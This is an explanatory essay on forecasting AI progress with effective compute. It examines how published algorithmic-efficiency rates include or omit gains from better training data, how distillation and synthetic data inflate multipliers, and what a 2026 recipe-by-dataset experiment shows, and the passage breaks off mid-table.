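# Steady or bounded: how forecasts of AI progress based on effective compute should treat gains from better training data

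## Effective compute and the place of data in it

Forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most desk work, usually start from the resources that go into building those systems. Of these, forecasters have tracked computation best. A developer makes a language model by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about why an influential 2020 forecast missed. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters count in factors of ten, called orders of magnitude (OOMs). Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year is about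 3.2x a year, and multiplying two factors means adding their OOMs.

Compute is useful for forecasting because performance changes smoothly with it. Researchers describe this relationship with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that links a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it trained on, and hence the compute used to train it.

### A curve that shifts left

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gives a simplified scaling law that uses money in place of compute. His numbers are illustrative rather than measured. A $1 million training run might produce a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million run 40%, and a $100 million run 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

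Now suppose that someone finds a better training method, and that the old method would need twice the compute to match it. The new method then has a compute multiplier of 2x. Amodei's 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and his 60% model costs $50 million instead of $100 million. Reading the other values off the same line gives this:

| Training cost | Tasks solved, old method | Tasks solved, new method |
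|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 34% | 40% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% |
| $50 million | 54% | 60% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% |

A compute multiplier shifts the curve of capability against compute to the left. With a 2x multiplier, a developer can pay half as much for the same model, or keep the budget and get a better one. Amodei observes that companies keep the budget, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. He adds that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, most of them small (about 1.2x), some around 2x, and a very few around 10x.

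Multipliers accumulate, and their running product leads to the central quantity. Effective compute is training compute times the accumulated compute multiplier:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute this way in its newsletter. Tom Davidson does the same in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. As the example shows, a figure in effective FLOP needs a reference year, the year whose software counts as 1x.

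The identity uses a single number for the multiplier, which is right only if the curve moves left by the same factor everywhere. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's multiplier was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that the multiplier changes with the amount of training compute. The runs were tiny by commercial standards, and Epoch AI's author warns against relying too heavily on one paper. But if the pattern holds at larger scales, a developer can raise the multiplier by using more training compute, without inventing anything.

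### From growth rates to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which Astral Codex Ten looks back on, set the pattern for many later forecasters. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing and used that rate to calculate when there would be enough. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model estimate the compute requirement in the same way and add the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research.

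The milestone gap is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute between today's models and the capability the forecaster cares about. If growth is constant, the time to reach the milestone is this gap divided by the growth rate in OOMs per year.

years to the milestone = milestone gap ÷ yearly growth in effective compute (both in OOMs)

For the growth rate, a convenient baseline comes from a review of Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025, using figures from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reproduces the comparison. Training compute grows 3.6x a year, which is the combined effect of larger budgets, cheaper computation and longer training runs. Software efficiency grows 3.0x a year. Together they give 10.7x. (Multiplying the rounded inputs gives 10.8x.) In OOMs:

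0.56 (compute) + 0.48 (software) ≈ 1.03 OOM a year

At that rate, a gap of 5 OOM closes in a little under five years. Software supplies almost half of the growth, so an error in its growth rate has a large effect on the forecast. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that software efficiency would improve by about 30% a year (0.11 OOM), whereas Crox's table gives 200% (0.48 OOM). Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the forecasting error to this difference. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

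Both baseline figures are old. The software rate matches the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023, before developers began putting substantial compute into the later stages of training. The compute rate was already on the low side when Crox used it, since Epoch AI's 2024 recommendation was 4x to 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM. Using 5x raises the total from 1.03 to about 1.18 OOM a year. Other estimates of the software rate are much higher than 3.0x. The older pair is still a reasonable baseline because it is public and simple, and a forecaster who prefers a newer number can replace just one term of the sum.

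### Software progress is what remains

Analysts can try to calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Researchers instead infer software progress from the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, as Ho and colleagues do.

They collected about 230 language models for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the score on standard test texts, taken mostly from Wikipedia. Their starting point was a known scaling law:

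L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow; A, B, α and β are constants. They added time to this law by replacing N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a model from a later year behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective N and effective D add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Their fit implied that the compute needed for a given score halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8x a year, which people round to 3x.

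In this procedure, the date stands for everything that changed between 2012 and 2023 other than the number of parameters and the number of tokens, including new architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) and better text. If the models of 2022 learned from cleaner text than the models of 2016, they scored better for the same N and D, and the fit attributed the difference to the date. Ho and colleagues list as a limitation that their measured savings cover both better algorithms and better data, and that their model cannot separate the two.

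Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A rival with better text, and everything else the same, reaches the same loss after 5 × 10^12 tokens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The better text has a compute multiplier of 2x. An analyst who sees only the two models' sizes, dates and scores will record a twofold gain in software, exactly as if the rival had invented a better optimiser.

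There is some reason to suspect that the hidden share is large. Epoch AI's author estimates software progress at around 10x a year but would not be surprised by anything from 2x to 50x. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms do not look that different. Better data could account for part of the discrepancy, as could scale-dependent gains, which fall into the same remainder. The author is not convinced that either explanation is enough on its own.

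### What "data quality" covers

Data quality means whatever makes a training token more useful. The simplest way to improve it is to filter out spam, duplicates and garbled pages, so that compute goes to text worth learning from. Developers also adjust the proportions of, for instance, code, mathematics and ordinary prose. They extract text from web pages more cleanly, or rewrite poor pages. Increasingly, they use existing models to write new material, called synthetic data. They also buy data that can't be scraped from the web. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to the newsletter, and some of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data goes to practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

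Training on more tokens of the same kind raises D, and therefore training compute, so a forecaster has already counted it in the 3.6x. Only an improvement in the quality of the tokens belongs in the multiplier. In practice, the amount and quality of data often increase together. In a 2026 experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview programme, researchers paired training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The newer collections came from broader scrapes of the web as well as from better curation, extraction and filtering.

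Distillation is a borderline case of better training data. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, whose output serves as unusually good training data. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Much of the apparent multiplier comes from this omission. Distillation also helps a developer catch up with an existing model far more than it helps anyone train a model better than all existing ones.

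### Does the data part go on compounding?

The data term is the part of effective compute's yearly multiplier that comes from better data. A forecaster who multiplies effective compute by 3.0x every year assumes, usually without noticing, that this term is steady, meaning that better data multiplies effective compute by the same factor in 2030 as it did in 2020. If the data term is instead bounded, its total gain approaches a fixed limit. This limit, called the ceiling, is the largest further multiplier that better data can give, counted from the forecast's start date.

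Gains from better training data could plausibly be either bounded or steady. A developer can remove the junk from a corpus only once, which suggests a ceiling. But people keep inventing new kinds of training data, and better models may write better synthetic text, which suggests that the gains could continue for a long time.

The historical rate does not establish whether gains from better data are steady or bounded, because Ho and colleagues built constant exponential growth into their equations. They did test whether the rate had changed at some point between 2016 and 2020. They found a pronounced difference around the start of 2017 and only marginal ones otherwise, but they describe the test as statistically underpowered. The test also covered the whole remainder, which combines data and algorithms, so faster gains from algorithms could have hidden a slowdown in gains from data. In its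 summary of the study, Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the overall rate will last.

Some arithmetic shows why a forecaster should care. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better data supplies half of the software rate, or 0.24 OOM a year, and that its ceiling is 3x, or 0.48 OOM. After five years:

- Steady data term: 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 OOM, a gain of about 16x.
- Bounded data term: at most 0.48 OOM, a gain of 3x.
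- Difference: at least 0.7 OOM, out of 5.2 OOM of total growth on the steady assumption.

Over one year, it hardly matters whether a forecast treats data gains as steady or bounded, because a gain of 0.24 orders of magnitude (OOM) is still well below the ceiling. Over ten years, the difference between the two treatments reaches 1.9 OOM out of 10.3, nearly a fifth of the forecast growth.

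## Checking whether a progress rate already includes data gains

A forecaster can attribute half of a 3.0x software rate to better data only if the rate includes gains from it. Some published rates include these gains and others mostly miss them, yet people quote both kinds side by side. Three questions are usually enough to find out what a rate includes.

- What was the yardstick? Every software rate describes a fall in the compute needed for "the same performance". Researchers measure performance either as loss on a fixed collection of text or as scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with checkable answers. Gains from better data show up mainly in benchmark scores.
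- Which models did the researchers include? The compute needed to match an old record usually falls faster than the compute needed to set a new one.
- Whose compute did they count? Most estimates count only the final training run and leave out any larger model that helped to produce the training data.

People who quote a progress rate often don't explain how it was measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of roughly 2x to 6x a year for algorithmic efficiency. It cites only a 2024 study and specifies only "equivalent performance", which could mean predicting Wikipedia or solving programming tasks. The range matches the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose 95% confidence interval for the time in which the required compute halves is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or an improvement of 1.8x to 6.3x a year. If this is the source, the rate was measured by loss on fixed text and mostly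 excludes gains from better data.

### Loss on fixed text

To estimate the 3x rate, Ho and colleagues started with more than 400 models, of which about 230 had complete enough records to use. They kept at most three models from any one publication, because models from the same team tend to share methods. They then tested around 90 versions of their scaling law by fitting each one to all the models but one and predicting the score of the one left out. The version they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores.

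In that version, the effective number of tokens for a model from year Y is:

effective D = D × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year and g is a growth rate that the fit supplies. Effective N has a growth rate of its own. Each growth rate implies a doubling time, and the two doubling times combine into one for effective compute:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(tokens)

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective tokens every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The fitted doubling time was 8.4 months.

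The uncertainty is much larger than the usual "3x" suggests. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing versions, the median doubling time hardly moved (7.8 months), but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or about 250x to 1.6x a year. A later recalculation with updated data, listed by Epoch AI, gives 1.5x to 64x a year. The equations also assume that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

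How much of the 3x comes from better data depends on which texts are used to test the models. Ho and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. If a developer replaced a third of its web pages with worked mathematics solutions and well-documented code, the resulting model would be much better at mathematics and programming. Its predictions of the next word in an encyclopedia article would hardly change, and they might get slightly worse, because encyclopedic prose would be a smaller share of its training data. The fit would therefore show almost no progress, even though users would notice a large improvement.

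The 3x rate includes some gains from better data. Removing spam and garbled pages leaves a larger share of clean prose, which helps a model predict Wikipedia. But the rate includes only the gains that improve the prediction of edited English, so it misses most of what developers now pay for, such as expert-written solutions and practice tasks.

A forecaster might hope to read the data share directly off the fit, since one of its parameters goes by the name of data efficiency. Ho and colleagues even divide the improvement between pairs of models into four parts, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which one could add the factors. Between a 2012 recurrent network (an older type of language model) and GPT-3, they attribute the improvement as follows:

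| Factor | Share of improvement |
|---|---|
| More parameters | 48.6% |
| More tokens | 32.4% |
| Parameter efficiency | 2.1% |
| Data efficiency | 16.8% |

Data efficiency makes up almost nine-tenths of the efficiency gains in this comparison. But it measures how fast the number of tokens needed for a given loss has fallen, and both better data and better algorithms reduce that number. The split also depends on the fitting procedure. Ho reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, though the total stayed reasonably stable.

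### Scores on benchmarks

Progress rates based on benchmarks include gains from better data, because a model trained on good mathematics text scores higher on mathematics questions. But within a year or two of a benchmark's release, the best models get nearly everything right, so the benchmark can't measure further progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted a capability number C for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark, so that models could share a scale without having taken the same tests. They then related capability to training compute F:

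C = k × log F + b

The slope k gives the gain in capability from more compute with the same methods and data, and the term b captures everything else. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. With k fixed, any rise in b over time is software progress, including progress from better data. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

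Because k is in the exponent, small errors in k can change the estimated rate a lot. The first two Llama generations imply rates of 5x and 4x, and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Across the three, the confidence intervals run from 1x to 50x. The Epoch AI researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different and trusted that estimate less. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7x, but they expect that method to understate progress because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. A cruder method, which looks for later models that used less compute to match an earlier one, gave rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

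The original estimate excluded models known to be distilled, because the compute of the final training run is a poor guide to what it took to build them. Adding them back changed the central estimate only slightly, to about 5x. This is mildly reassuring, but developers rarely disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may also be distilled.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and instead includes distilled ones. Scher set thresholds every five points on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60x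 a year, and their median gives 16x. Taking other research into account as well, Scher estimates 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

This method is very sensitive to individual models. The 45-point threshold implies a fall of about 30,000x a year, while the 50-point threshold implies 2x. This is partly because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to pass 45 points, used an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges in the full post that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average drops to 44x and the median stays at 16x.

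The larger issue for a forecaster is that Scher measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a developer has already done. Followers can train on the leader's output, and they know in advance that the goal is reachable. Scher argues that distilled models belong in this measurement because existing models will in practice help to train later ones. That is sensible for estimating how soon a small company could copy today's best system. But forecasting a capability that no model yet has requires the rate of progress at the frontier, which Scher explicitly says he is not estimating.

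Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a third yardstick in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the time horizon measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI lists their rate as 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x. They model algorithmic progress as partly a product of spending on compute, so if compute growth slows in their forecast, software progress slows too.

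The table lists these estimates beside Ho's personal guess, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. That guess covers all training compute, including post-training, which is the training done after a model has learned to predict text, such as practice on tasks with scored answers.

| Estimate | Rate a year | Interval | Yardstick | Better data included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | Only in small part |
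| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x (95%, across Llama generations) | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Yes, without known distillation |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | Index of ten benchmarks | Yes, with distillation |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | Time horizon | Yes |
| Ho's guess in Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | Judgement across studies | Yes |

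Both rates in this table are 3x, but Whitfill and colleagues' figure includes any gains that better data brings on long practical tasks, while the 2024 figure mostly excludes them.

Dividing the benchmark rate of 6x by the fixed-text rate of 3x does not reliably show that better data contributes 2x a year, because the intervals are far too wide and the studies differ in more than how they measure progress. The 2024 study stops at 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The benchmark-based studies include newer models and some gains from post-training. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which Ho thinks should make people slightly more sceptical of fast rates, though not much more, because the models do generalise to some extent.

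A few other figures are available, but none is precise enough to settle the matter. Ho estimates 2x to 5x a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but does far better on a general knowledge benchmark. For post-training alone, Epoch AI lists an informal estimate by Anthropic of 3x a year, given without any reasoning. It also lists gains of 5x to 30x from individual techniques and about 10x from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but these are one-off gains, so a forecaster can't use them as yearly rates. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei puts software progress at about 4x a year without specifying a measure, and readers have disagreed about whether he meant to include better data. A forecaster who uses his number has to assume an answer and should state it.

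### The part that experiments leave unexplained

Applying the halving time from Ho and colleagues to the whole period from 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues were cautious about this figure, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the gain piece by piece. They trained small models with and without particular inventions, measured the difference in compute, and extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. Any gain they couldn't explain this way might then come from data.

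In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they explained 6,930x of the 22,000x, which left a factor of 3.18x. In the revised version they explain 3,360x, which leaves 6.5x. The revised total has three parts:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7x from the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training tokens
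- 2.6x from everything else they tested

If the leftover measured gains from better data, those gains would be about 0.05 OOM a year over eleven years in the first version and 0.07 in the second, small enough that a forecaster could almost ignore them. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They list data selection as one possible source of the leftover, along with better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), a long tail of small inventions, and errors in their own extrapolation. The leftover grew between the two versions without anyone learning anything new about data. One of the co-authors has said publicly that they do not claim that data must account for the leftover, or that the leftover explains improvements in capability more broadly.

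The 22,000x estimate is also too uncertain for the subtraction. Over nine years, the ends of the 2024 study's confidence interval correspond to total gains of about 190x and 17 million x. At the lower end, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues account for far exceed the total, so nothing is left over. Both sides of the subtraction are based on loss, so the result would not measure the effect of better data on benchmark scores even if the figures were exact.

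If the extrapolation holds, the experiments show that most of the measured gain came from two changes whose value grows with compute. Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88% of the revised total, measured in orders of magnitude.

Critics of the eight-month figure use a thought experiment to show how this distorts a rate. In it, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then build larger models without improving their methods. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Someone measuring software progress against the older models would therefore record a tenfold gain over seven years, or about 1.4x a year, even though methods had not improved since the switch.

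The measured rate depends on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network handles each token. Compared with LSTMs, the compute multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is a constant 2x, so its growth rate is zero. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* supports the general pattern. It estimates the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, while some other well-known architecture changes do not improve training efficiency.

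A forecast that starts from today's models needs gains relative to those models. Part of the historical rate comes from the advantage of transformers over LSTMs growing with scale. That part doesn't count, because today's developers already use transformers. A forecaster who attributes a fixed share of the whole historical rate to data counts some of that growing advantage as a data gain. Measuring data gains directly avoids this problem, though those gains may also change with scale.

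The critique is limited because it rests on tiny training runs and its result is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, a subject on which Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before most of the recent investment in post-training. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent gains do.

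### Counting data twice

To give data its own term, a forecaster splits the rate if it already includes gains from better data, or adds a term if the rate mostly leaves them out. Adding a data term to a rate that already includes those gains is the most common way to count the same progress twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that better data is worth 2x a year, or 0.30 OOM.

| Starting rate | Correct step | Software growth a year |
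|---|---|---|
| 3x on fixed text (0.48 OOM) | Add 0.30 for data | 0.78 OOM |
| 6x on benchmarks (0.78 OOM) | Split into 0.30 for data and 0.48 for the rest | 0.78 OOM |
| 6x on benchmarks (0.78 OOM) | Add 0.30 for data (error) | 1.08 OOM |

I chose the numbers so that the two correct routes agree.

The two routes will rarely match when real estimates are used, and the size of the mismatch gives a rough idea of how much to trust either one. The error in the last row adds 1.5 OOM (about 32x) of effective compute over five years with no evidence to support it.

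The opposite mistake is to attribute a large share of the fixed-text rate to better data. A forecaster who attributes half of the 3.0x to data and then caps that half is mostly capping gains from better algorithms.

An estimate that multiplies several factors needs the same check for each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies annual growth of 4.5x in training compute by 3x for pre-training efficiency and another 3x for post-training, so effective compute grows more than 30x a year. The two 3x factors don't overlap, because the pre-training figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who deliberately left out post-training. Replacing that figure with the benchmark-based 6x would create an overlap, because the 6x already includes some post-training gains. Adding a separate data term could then count the same gains a third time, since much of the data that developers now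 buy is for post-training.

Even when factors don't overlap, their product may not equal the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7x when they measured their inventions one at a time and multiplied the results, but 7.9x when they put the same inventions into one model. A multiplier for better data that was measured on its own could also shrink when a developer combines better data with other improvements.

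### Leaving out the teacher's compute

DistilBERT's training used 3% of its teacher's compute, which taken at face value is a multiplier of 33x. Adding the teacher's training run brings the total to 103% of the teacher's compute, and the multiplier falls just below 1x. If the developer distils ten such models from one teacher, each model's share is a tenth of the teacher's compute plus its own 3%, and the multiplier is about 7.7x.

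The right figure depends on the forecast. 33x is fair for estimating how much less compute a follower needs to match an existing model, because the teacher already exists. Distillation should count for little in a forecast of a new capability. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest run to date took 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to train a model better than the teacher with another 10^25 FLOP.

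Synthetic data raises the same problem less obviously, because the multiplier may leave out the compute used to generate the data. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the generating model. Suppose training a model with N parameters normally takes D tokens, or 6ND operations. With synthetic text, the model reaches the same score after D/5 tokens, or 1.2ND operations, an apparent multiplier of 5x. But if the generating model has ten times as many parameters, producing the text took 2 × 10N × D/5, or 4ND operations. The total is 5.2ND, so the real multiplier is about 1.15x.

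Reusing the text across training runs raises the multiplier. With ten runs, writing the text adds only 0.4ND to each, and the multiplier is 3.75x. A developer with strict filters would throw away most of what the larger model writes, which lowers the multiplier.

Published rates can't be corrected for this, because developers seldom report how much synthetic text they used or what it took to produce. Ho, Denain and colleagues suspect that many models from the year before their study were trained on synthetic data, but they could not find a sensible threshold for excluding them. They also think OpenAI's o3, a record-setting model at its release, may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, even rates at the frontier count some of the compute used for GPT-4.5 as software progress.

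The cleaner approach is to count the compute used to write and filter data as training compute, and to use the smaller multiplier. If the figures for that don't exist, a forecaster can keep the larger multiplier in the data term, but its growth then depends on developers using more compute to generate data each year. If total compute growth slows, growth in this part of the data term should slow too.

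## Measuring how much past efficiency came from better data

The most direct way to measure data's share of past efficiency gains is to train models on old and new text and compare them. Until 2026, the case for a large share rested mainly on the judgement of people who train models. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for that view.

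### Millidge's case

Millidge's clearest example is a comparison of Meta's Llama 2 models, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 2025. He writes that their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and learned largely from synthetic text, as a sign of how far performance can rise without more parameters or compute. As evidence of spending on data, he points to the supplier Scale AI, which, like Surge AI, had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge thinks it plausible that developers' spending on data grows 3x to 4x a year, about as fast as their spending on compute, though he says he lacks the figures to claim it.

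None of this evidence isolates the effect of better text. Alibaba used more and better text, so part of Qwen3's lead may come from extra training compute, which a forecast counts separately. The revenue figures measure what developers pay for data, which may be a poor guide to how much compute it saves them. Millidge is fairly sure of his claim from experience in the field, but he offers no detailed evidence and describes it as, in theory, "just vibes".

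Millidge's account also shows why a data multiplier depends on the tasks used to compare the models. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. He expects Llama 2 to do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses to compare models.

Millidge proposed an experiment to see whether changes in the recipe (the architecture plus the training settings) or changes in the text mattered more. He suggested holding compute fixed and training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 text and on 2025 text. He said he would bet heavily on the text.

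### Crossing seven recipes with seven collections

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2 by the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of UltraFineWeb started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

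Patel and Han then worked as follows:

1. They trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP they trained all 49 pairs of recipe and collection.
2. At each budget they tried different splits between parameters and tokens, and used the loss on unseen text from the same collection to pick the best split.
3. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about English text.
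4. They plotted score against compute and read the compute multipliers off the curves.

They used benchmark scores because any fixed test text would favour the collections that resemble it.

The results at 10^19 FLOP were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Range per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x to 1.57x |
| Newer recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x to 1.29x |
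| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

Patel and Han give the joint gain as a yearly rate, and the 15x is that rate compounded over six years.

The 12.0x probably reflects the quality of the text more than its quantity. Under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses roughly 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText can supply that many without repetition, so the later collections would have gained little from being much larger. At larger budgets, OpenWebText would run out, and the comparison would mix quantity with quality.

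The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, although it is newer and larger. It combines 22 sources, including research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Patel and Han suspect that little of this helps a model answer questions about ordinary English prose.

Their finding may also explain why DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used compute more efficiently than two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher matches their scores on a benchmark that asks models to pick the sensible ending to a passage, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. No algorithm in DeepMind's paper obviously accounts for the gap, but the training data differed. Both 2023 families were trained on the Pile, while DeepMind assembled its own dataset.

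### From multipliers to a share

Because multipliers compound, their shares have to be calculated from their logarithms:

data share = log 12.0 ÷ (log 12.0 + log 3.7) = 1.08 ÷ (1.08 + 0.57) ≈ 65%

Measured in orders of magnitude, newer text contributed about 1.9 times as much as newer recipes. Patel and Han summarize the result as 3.24x more of the gain coming from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. A reader could easily take that figure to mean that data contributed three-quarters of the progress.

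Taking the ends of the yearly ranges that favour each side gives a share between 59% and 72%. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about the recipes to be larger, because they could only tune each one to a limited extent. They focused on the peak learning rate, which controls how much a model adjusts its parameters at each step. For OLMo-2 they used the settings Ai2 had published for small models, but for the other recipes they estimated the learning rate themselves. If those estimates were poor, the experiment overstates the gain from newer recipes.

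*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a much lower figure for data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier literature that data selection gave a gain of at most 3x, but they call this highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. They find most older web collections within 3x of each other but cite a gain of 10x for DCLM, a collection from 2024. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Gundlach and colleagues cover only 2012 to 2023, which leaves out the most heavily filtered collections, and measure progress by loss rather than benchmark scores. Their revised paper cites Patel and Han's experiment, but their own runs all use one collection and so do not replicate it.

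### Why the separate gains do not multiply

The 65% share is calculated as if the two separate gains made up the total. Multiplying 12.0x by 3.7x gives 44x over six years, or 1.88x a year. But when Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, they measured only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. The range around that yearly rate corresponds to a total of 11x to 20x, well below 44x.

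Their conclusion that the two gains are mostly independent seems to contradict this. They base it on the scores of the 49 pairs at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, to which they fitted a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the collection

This sum explains 88% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.88). The remaining 12% comes from interactions between recipe and text, plus noise.

Gains in score can add up almost perfectly while compute multipliers fail to multiply, because a multiplier also depends on how fast the score rises with compute. If that relationship is roughly a straight line, then:

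OOMs of compute saved = lead in points ÷ points gained per tenfold increase in compute

Suppose newer text adds 6 points at a given budget, a newer recipe adds 3, and the two together add exactly 9. Suppose also that the score of the model with both improvements rises slightly faster with compute than the others do. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Improvement | Lead in points | Points per tenfold compute | Compute saved |
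|---|---|---|---|
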